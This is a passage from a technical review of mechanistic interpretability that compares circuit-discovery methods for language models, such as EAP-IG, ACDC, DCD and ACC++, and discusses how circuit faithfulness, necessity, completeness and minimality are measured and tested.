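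Rai and colleagues checked whether this happens in real models by deliberately mixing tasks. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing repeated sequences, and entity binding, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. They searched with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives the faithfulness of three of their circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
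|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's scores look normal, although it covers two tasks and each task's own circuit fails on the other task. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, but it matches that circuit's faithfulness. More than half of the addition circuit's edges must therefore be dispensable or replaceable.

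Mechanisms can merge into one circuit even when the mixture is unbalanced. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on 30% IOI prompts and 70% repeated sequences was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But merging doesn't always happen. When Rai and colleagues ran plain EAP on the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

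### Transfer between variants of one task

A single task could hide the same problem, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, they replaced names with labels such as "Person X", added a third person, or changed which box the prompt asks about. They found a circuit $C_i$ for each variant $i$ and measured how much faithfulness $f$ drops when that circuit replaces variant $j$'s own circuit on $j$'s test prompts $D_j$:

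$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j).$$

A transfer fails if this drop is larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts. They estimated that variation by resampling the prompts and comparing the resulting faithfulness scores.

They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In IOI, the circuits for names and letter labels failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letter labels, compared with 0.83 for the letter-label circuit. On names, the letter-label circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Each circuit still recovers more than half of the behaviour on the other variant, so the two mechanisms, if they differ, probably share parts.

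One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The mechanism for one variant may contain the mechanism for the other, or one of the circuits may be incomplete. In IOI, for example, "ABBA" prompts have the first name mentioned as the answer, and "BABA" prompts have the second. Rai and colleagues used exact edge patching in GPT-2 small and found a BABA circuit that scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. So a circuit that works for both orders exists, but a search using only ABBA prompts doesn't find it.

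### Data-driven Circuit Discovery

The variants above required someone to guess which differences matter. Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), the method that Rai and colleagues propose, looks for groups in the scores themselves, before averaging them. Their implementation works as follows:

1. Compute an EAP-IG score for every edge on every example separately.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
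3. Compress each example's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most.
4. Group the examples with $k$-means clustering, which puts each example in the group with the nearest centre.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
6. Test every circuit on held-out examples from all the groups.

In the two-head example, step 2 would give $(1,0)$ for every input in group 1 and $(0,1)$ for every input in group 2, so the clustering would separate the groups. If both heads contributed 0.5 on every input, every input would have the same list, $(1,1)$.

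However a dataset is split, the circuits found in its parts differ somewhat. As a control, Rai and colleagues therefore divided the same examples at random into the same number of groups, with the same sizes.

DCD separated mixtures of different tasks in all three models, and every group contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 small, it produced three groups of repeated sequences and four of IOI prompts. The sequence circuits were faithful on sequences but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from the random groups were about equally faithful on both tasks.

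The results within a task are weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which each variant's circuit failed on the other, DCD put 100% of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples into groups dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, DCD wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to give DCD the number of variants within a task, because its automatic rule typically chose about ten groups when there were only two or three variants.

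A clean grouping doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, either. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, yet the circuit for each kind lost at most 0.03 in faithfulness when applied to the other. The edge scores seem to reflect the form of a prompt as well as the computation that produces the answer.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, apply a similar idea to a model's answers. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and described each answer by its meaning and by its attribution, which is how strongly learned features of the question raised or lowered the scores of the answer's words. Grouping the answers by meaning produced groups that fit the attributions poorly, and vice versa. Answers with the same meaning can therefore have different attribution patterns. But attribution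 depends on the exact words of each answer, so differences in wording could explain part of this result.

### ACC++: a circuit for every prompt

Tracing each prompt separately avoids averaging altogether. ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, does this by asking why each attention head attends where it does. When a head attends from a destination token $d$ to a source token $s$, its attention score before the softmax is

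$$x_d^\top\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$ to split the score into contributions from paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$. An earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal.

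ACC++ ranks the candidate signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. It then repeats this for the heads that sent them. The search starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It needs only one ordinary forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

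Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings in both name orders. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges, counting two edges as the same only if they also use the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording.

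Head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, belongs to the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each, a difference that comparing heads alone would miss. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". This can't work in an ABBA prompt, where the answer is the first name, so head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

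The same approach also separated languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by name order and then by language, although the languages shared many components. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits, but this is based on only six language pairs.

The evidence that these are different mechanisms is incomplete. Removing some of the selected signals often affected performance on IOI, so at least part of what ACC++ finds affects the model's output. But Franco and colleagues call the descriptions of the signals suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical test. The tracing also stops at MLP blocks, so two signals that look different could still come from the same earlier computation.

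### High-scoring and low-scoring examples

Researchers can also divide a dataset by a measured property of its examples. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* does this for SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Lee, Hong and Lee scored every training question on how consistently the model favours the correct answer during training, how large its early error is, and how well the question's gradient matches the gradient on validation questions.

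For each score, Lee, Hong and Lee ran EAP-IG separately on the highest- and lowest-scoring questions. They corrupted the inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the whole question. The six circuits used similar early and late layers but differed in the middle ones. They interpret this as a difference in how the model processes the questions, such as a default route for easy questions and additional attention pathways for hard ones.

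Their ablations don't establish that high- and low-consistency questions use different mechanisms. Removing the top 250 edges of the high-consistency circuit reduced the gap between the two groups by 99.98%. Removing the low-consistency circuit reduced it by 98.05%, and removing random edges reduced it by 27%. Both circuits therefore seem to matter for both groups. Running each circuit alone on the other group's questions would be a more direct test, but the low-consistency group probably includes many questions the model gets wrong, which makes faithfulness harder to interpret.

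### Word frequency and phantom specialization

The studies above changed the form of the prompts or selected examples that could differ in many ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues kept the task and prompt form fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

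They drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, matched them for length, and added a control condition that followed the words' natural frequencies. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table compares the circuits' edges and accuracy.

| Model | Jaccard similarity, same condition | Jaccard similarity, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
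|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for different conditions overlap less than circuits for the same condition, and the gap is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also larger. But even circuits for the same condition differ considerably, and a circuit loses only one to three percentage points of accuracy on other conditions. A researcher who looked only at the edges might therefore be too quick to conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Makou and colleagues call the mismatch between edges and accuracy "phantom specialization".

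They attribute this to redundancy, since a small change in the inputs can affect which connections ACDC keeps when several can do the same job. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, though they still included many heads from a well-known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, one head records the previous word at each position, and another uses this record to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

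In another test, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added "band-specific" edges, which they define as those found in only one condition. Accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the edges' own condition. This result is less informative than it appears, because the gains equal the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuits, which they elsewhere attribute to edges found in most conditions. The test therefore seems to have restored each full circuit, in which case it repeats the transfer result in the table.

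Transfer was also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands had only 71.7% on the rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer can therefore fail in one direction because the searches kept different amounts of a mechanism. Size can't explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, since their circuits all had the same share of edges, but some of those circuits may also have been incomplete.

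### The interchange tests and a control

Makou and colleagues next tested whether the bands have interchangeable internal states. They ran the model on two copying prompts with words from different bands. At the last token, they replaced the residual stream of the first run with that of the second and checked whether the model predicted the second prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

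This result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it sounds. The best layer for the swap was late in every model, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, while swaps in the first few layers had no effect on the prediction. By the late layers, the residual stream at the last token may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the model had computed the answer in two different ways. The result shows that later layers can read the answer in the same form for all bands, but not that the earlier computation is the same.

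The bands do differ in at least one respect. Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. They found that the prediction settled on its final form 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words, but they don't know why.

A control with two known mechanisms gives better support for the overall conclusion. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a token from the prompt; after the other, it must use a fixed table memorised during training. In six of the trained models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP blocks did the opposite. The same search and transfer tests clearly separated the two mechanisms. Circuits for the same cue had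 a Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different cues. Same-cue circuits also transferred almost perfectly, whereas adding the edges specific to one cue did not help on the other.

This control is much simpler than a difference that might arise naturally in a large model. The method also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together and doesn't examine what the edge carries, so it could miss a difference like the one in head 9.9, where the same component receives different input signals. The results of Makou and colleagues are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues, because changing the order of names affects which cues identify the answer, while changing word frequency doesn't.

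### Telling different mechanisms from different circuits

Two small networks illustrate tests that can tell these cases apart. In the first, each group relies on its own head, as before, and the score is $a+b$. The second is the earlier two-unit example with the score $\max(a,b)$, where either head alone is enough on every input. In both networks, ACDC could return $a$ as the circuit for group 1 and $b$ as the circuit for group 2.

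| Test | Separate heads: $a+b$ | Redundant heads: $\max(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit containing only $a$ on group 2 | Score is 0 | Score is 1 |
| On a group 1 input, give $a$ its value from a group 2 input | Score falls from 1 to 0 | Score stays at 1 |
| Repeat the search on group 1 in a different order | Always finds $a$ | Finds $a$ or $b$ |

Cross-group transfer is the most direct test, but a circuit can pass it just because it is large enough to contain several mechanisms. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks for this reason. The test should also keep only the edges that the search selected, because otherwise even a very incomplete circuit can appear to transfer. When Makou and colleagues let every selected component keep all its outgoing connections, the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

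An interchange test needs to replace an intermediate result. In both small networks, the final score is always 1, so copying it from one group to the other changes nothing. For IOI, an informative experiment would be to run an ABBA prompt but give head 9.9 the signals it receives on a BABA prompt with the same names. If the head then attended to the wrong name, this would support the view that it relies on different signals for the two name orders.

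Extracting circuits repeatedly from the same group gives a baseline for overlap, because even these circuits can differ. Rai and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same variant. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for names and letter labels had a similarity of 0.30. In Llama, the circuits for sums in symbols and sums in words had a similarity of 0.35, but they transferred almost without loss. Overlap well below the baseline shows that the search results depend on the difference between the groups. It takes the transfer test to distinguish these two cases.

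High overlap between circuits can also mislead, because heads and MLP blocks can take part in many computations, so two tasks can use the same components without using the same mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of whole components for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuits found by EAP-IG had Jaccard similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 for every pair of tasks, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

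## Measuring whether a circuit is faithful

Two circuits can contain the same components and still compute different things, so researchers judge a circuit mainly by running it. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. The usual score is

$$F(C)=\frac{Y_C-Y_\varnothing}{Y_M-Y_\varnothing},$$

where $Y_M$ is the full model's average result on the task metric, $Y_C$ is the result with only the circuit intact, and $Y_\varnothing$ is the result with everything ablated.

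Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, and ablating everything lowers it to 0.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.9 has a faithfulness of $2.4/3=0.8$, and one with a logit difference of 4.1 has a faithfulness of $3.6/3=1.2$. Scores above 1 arise when the components outside the circuit lower the logit difference on balance, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Such a circuit outperforms the full model on the task, so it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that scores 1.

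Papers differ in how they treat scores above 1. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports them as overshoot, Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap them at 1 when they summarise results, and some benchmarks give circuits a better score for them. There is also no natural pass mark, but Hanna and colleagues aimed for 0.85, and others have adopted that figure.

The faithfulness score also depends on the lower reference point. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. This ratio matches the normalised score only if the fully ablated model has no preference between the names. If the corrupted prompts swap the names, the ablated model might score −3.5 where the full model scores 3.5. A circuit with no preference between the names would then score 0% by the simple ratio but 50% by the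 normalised formula.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. Necessity is a separate property, which researchers measure by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact:

$$N(C)=\frac{Y_M-Y_{M\setminus C}}{Y_M-Y_\varnothing}.$$

This is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "kill". In the two-unit example, a circuit that contains only $a$ has the following scores.

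| Output | Faithfulness of $\{a\}$ | Necessity of $\{a\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Running a circuit alone is the same as ablating the rest of the model, so a circuit's faithfulness always equals 1 minus the necessity of the rest. A perfect faithfulness score therefore shows that the model can perform the task without the other components, but not that the circuit itself is necessary.

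The difference also appears in trained models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. The circuits' average faithfulness was 1.01, and 14 of the 16 scored at least 0.95. Ablating the circuit reduced the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts. For some prompts, the circuit reproduced the prediction, but the word kept much of its probability when the circuit was removed, which suggests that other pathways support the same word.

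Another common test of sufficiency is to denoise the whole circuit at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this test is more permissive than ablating everything outside the circuit. The clean activations also reach later components outside the circuit, which can help produce the answer unless they are ablated.

### Completeness and minimality

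Wang and colleagues introduced completeness because a faithful circuit can leave out a working duplicate. A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|Y_{C\setminus K}-Y_{M\setminus K}|$$

should be small. If the output is $\max(a,b)$ and the circuit is $\{a\}$, removing $a$ leaves the circuit with an output of 0 and the model with an output of 1. The circuit $\{a,b\}$ has no such gap.

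The best-known circuit in the field, found by Wang and colleagues, has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. A greedy search for subsets with large gaps found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test.

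A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a logit difference only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It was more faithful than the full circuit but less complete, failing the completeness test even on random subsets.

Many later papers use a test that takes less compute, removing the whole circuit at once. Chen and colleagues prefer this test because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because removing the circuit should eliminate the behaviour. Completeness in this sense measures the same thing as necessity, but on a reversed scale.

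Removing the whole circuit can fail to reveal duplicates, even when combined with a faithfulness test. Suppose the output is $\min(a,\max(b,c))$ and the circuit is $\{a,b\}$. The circuit alone gives the right output, and removing it brings the output to 0, so it passes both tests. But if only $b$ is removed, the circuit fails while the model still gives the right output through $c$. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this difference shows that the circuit is missing $c$.

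Minimality means that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. For Wang and colleagues, a component $v$ earns its place if removing it matters after some other set $K$ has gone:

$$|Y_{C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})}-Y_{C\setminus K}|\ \text{is large for some } K.$$

This definition is designed to include backups. In $\max(a,b)$, unit $a$ counts because it matters once $b$ is missing. Every head in the IOI circuit met the definition, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

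*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses stricter definitions, which would rule out $\{a,b\}$ because one unit is enough. It distinguishes four levels of minimality, which the table applies to a network adapted from the paper's example. The network combines six units by exclusive-or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Unit $v_1$ copies the input $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ copy the input $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ compute $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The identical pairs cancel out, which leaves $x_2$ as the output.

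| Level | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | $\{v_1\}$ |

Testing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. In the locally minimal circuit, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone gives the wrong output, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which gives the correct output by itself.

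### How the measurement changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies in 2024 and found that no two used the same procedure. They then evaluated the manually discovered IOI circuit in several reasonable ways.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
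| Use activations from another prompt instead of means | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific edges at specific token positions, gave a median score well above 100%. If they had measured it this way, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

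The order of averaging and dividing matters because the denominator, the model's logit difference, is small on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives $2/2.25=89\%$. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely across prompts, so an average near 100% can hide some scores that are far too low and others that are far too high.

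*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extends this finding to circuits found by automated search. It measures the normalised faithfulness of four IOI circuits with three kinds of replacement value.

| Circuit | Mean | Another prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
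| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit appears almost perfectly faithful when the replacement values come from another prompt, but its score overshoots 1 by nearly half when they are means. The manual circuit's score is closer to 1 than the ACDC circuit's in two columns, but much further from 1 in the third. A ranking of circuits therefore needs to specify the type of replacement value used.

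The effect of choosing nodes or edges also depends on the task. Using edges instead of nodes raised scores on IOI but lowered accuracy on the copying task that Makou and colleagues studied. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is defined, for example by ablating edges if the circuit is made of edges.

No such rule determines which replacement value to use, because that choice partly defines the task. If the replacement values are zeros, as with DiscoGP's masks, an IOI circuit must also supply what the prompts share, such as the expectation that a name comes next. The task also depends on the replacement value in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, which studies a model's refusal of harmful requests. Its corrupted run uses the same harmful prompt but removes a direction associated with refusal from the activations. The paper calls the result a "reconstruction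 circuit" because it may not be the circuit that normally produces refusal from the prompt.

### Why overlap is not a substitute

Comparing a new circuit with a known one is easier than settling these questions, and overlap tends to rise with faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. The Jaccard similarity between two circuits' nodes correlated at 0.86 with how faithful one circuit was on the other's task.

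Most of that relationship comes from the easy cases, in which two circuits share almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in either direction, so a single overlap figure can't predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

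Overlap also gives every part the same weight. The edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block is often essential, so a circuit that lacks it can fail even if it contains nearly all the right parts. This helps explain how an EAP circuit with at least 90% of the manual IOI circuit's nodes could have a faithfulness of zero.

Even when the program a network implements is known, its reference circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting its value to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under that ablation. If the ablation instead substitutes the value from another prompt, nothing changes because the positions are the same, and the edge can be left out.

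Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their reference circuit, but the search methods they tested used values from other prompts, so the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference and the search, and applied all the methods to edges, three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Searching for the worst inputs

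An average over prompts gives little information about the prompts on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these failures in three circuits found by hand. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all one million pairs.

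| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If a model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of less than one in two million.

The worst cases for IOI often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". On these pairs, the circuit predicted "file", although the clean prompt didn't contain that word. In both tasks, components outside the circuit seem to matter on certain inputs.

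The Greater-Than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases combined a late start year, such as 94, with a corrupted year of 01. The valid answers for two such years differ as much as possible, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

This is a harsh test, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired the prompts at random. The usual IOI pairs differ only in the names, but here the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object. The ablated components could therefore insert false information about the rest of the sentence, which may account for some of the divergence.

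Despite its name, the method samples inputs at random instead of optimising them to cause failures, so its statistical guarantee is limited. For example, the sixth-largest divergence among 1,049 independent pairs has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the true 99th percentile, but this doesn't limit how large the divergence can be on the worst 1% of pairs. The prompts also vary little. The IOI dataset, for instance, contains only eight objects.

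### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also reproduce the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by counting how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. When the model was wrong, a circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer.

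GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, in which it chooses between two names. The table shows each circuit's agreement with the model for two kinds of replacement value.

| Circuit | Mean: model right | Mean: model wrong | Another prompt: model right | Another prompt: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
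| EAP-IG with KL divergence | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the manual circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and agrees with the model on 98.8% of prompts. Both figures are high even though the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. A circuit that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

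The objective of the three automated searches was to match the model's whole output distribution, not the correct answers, so it doesn't explain the gap. The rarity of errors during the search doesn't fully explain it either. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B answered 38% of the examples used to find a circuit incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

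Some of these gaps arise because models tend to make errors on close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a correct answer of similar confidence. On the same science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of the matched correct answers. The gap remained on IOI, where the manual circuit with mean ablation reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

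The gap can also shrink because agreement on correct answers gets worse. For the manual docstring circuit, taking replacement values from another prompt instead of using means reduced the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly by lowering this agreement from 77.1% to 47.2%.

Giving errors more weight during the search helps the circuit reproduce the model's errors, but it also creates many more disagreements on correct answers. When errors received half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2 small's usual error rate, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts, but would disagree with the model on about 7,600 more prompts that the model gets right.

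Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads at particular token positions that would make the manual IOI circuit reproduce more of the full model's errors, and added 63 of these head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at most. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, raised it to 20.4%.

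The additions recovered 137 errors, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. Information about the object changed the signals that normally keep the name movers from copying the repeated name, so the name movers copied the wrong name. Replacing the object's information with that of the word "snack" restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. This fits the IOI circuit's poor results on kisses and necklaces, since the object has no role in the manual account.

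Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit predicts some of the model's errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, as they propose, a prompt that repeats both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence that mentions the correct name again, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

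A circuit must reproduce the model's errors to fully explain its behavior, but reproducing them doesn't guarantee a full explanation. When there are only two possible answers, a circuit can make the same mistake as the model for a different reason.

### Proofs over continuous ranges

All of these tests use a finite number of inputs, and a circuit can match the model on every tested input but differ from it on others. Suppose a model computes $x+\max(0,x-1)$, and a circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree at $x=0$, 0.5 and 1, but differ by 0.2 at $x=1.2$.

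Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Their method can certify two kinds of agreement. Input robustness requires

$$\|f_C(z)-f_M(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ in the region},$$

where $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the outputs of the circuit and the model, $\delta$ is the permitted difference, and the ablated components have fixed values. Patching robustness instead fixes the input and lets the ablated components take the values they would have on any input in the region.

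To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. To check patching robustness, they give the model and the circuit separate inputs, and the model supplies the values for the components outside the circuit. Like ACDC, the search removes components one at a time, but it keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the difference stays within a set limit.

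They compared this method with a search that checks only sampled inputs, running both on small image classifiers. The table gives the average circuit size, in neurons or filters, and the share of 100 circuits that were robust to small input changes.

| Images | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proved: size | Proved: robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
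| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

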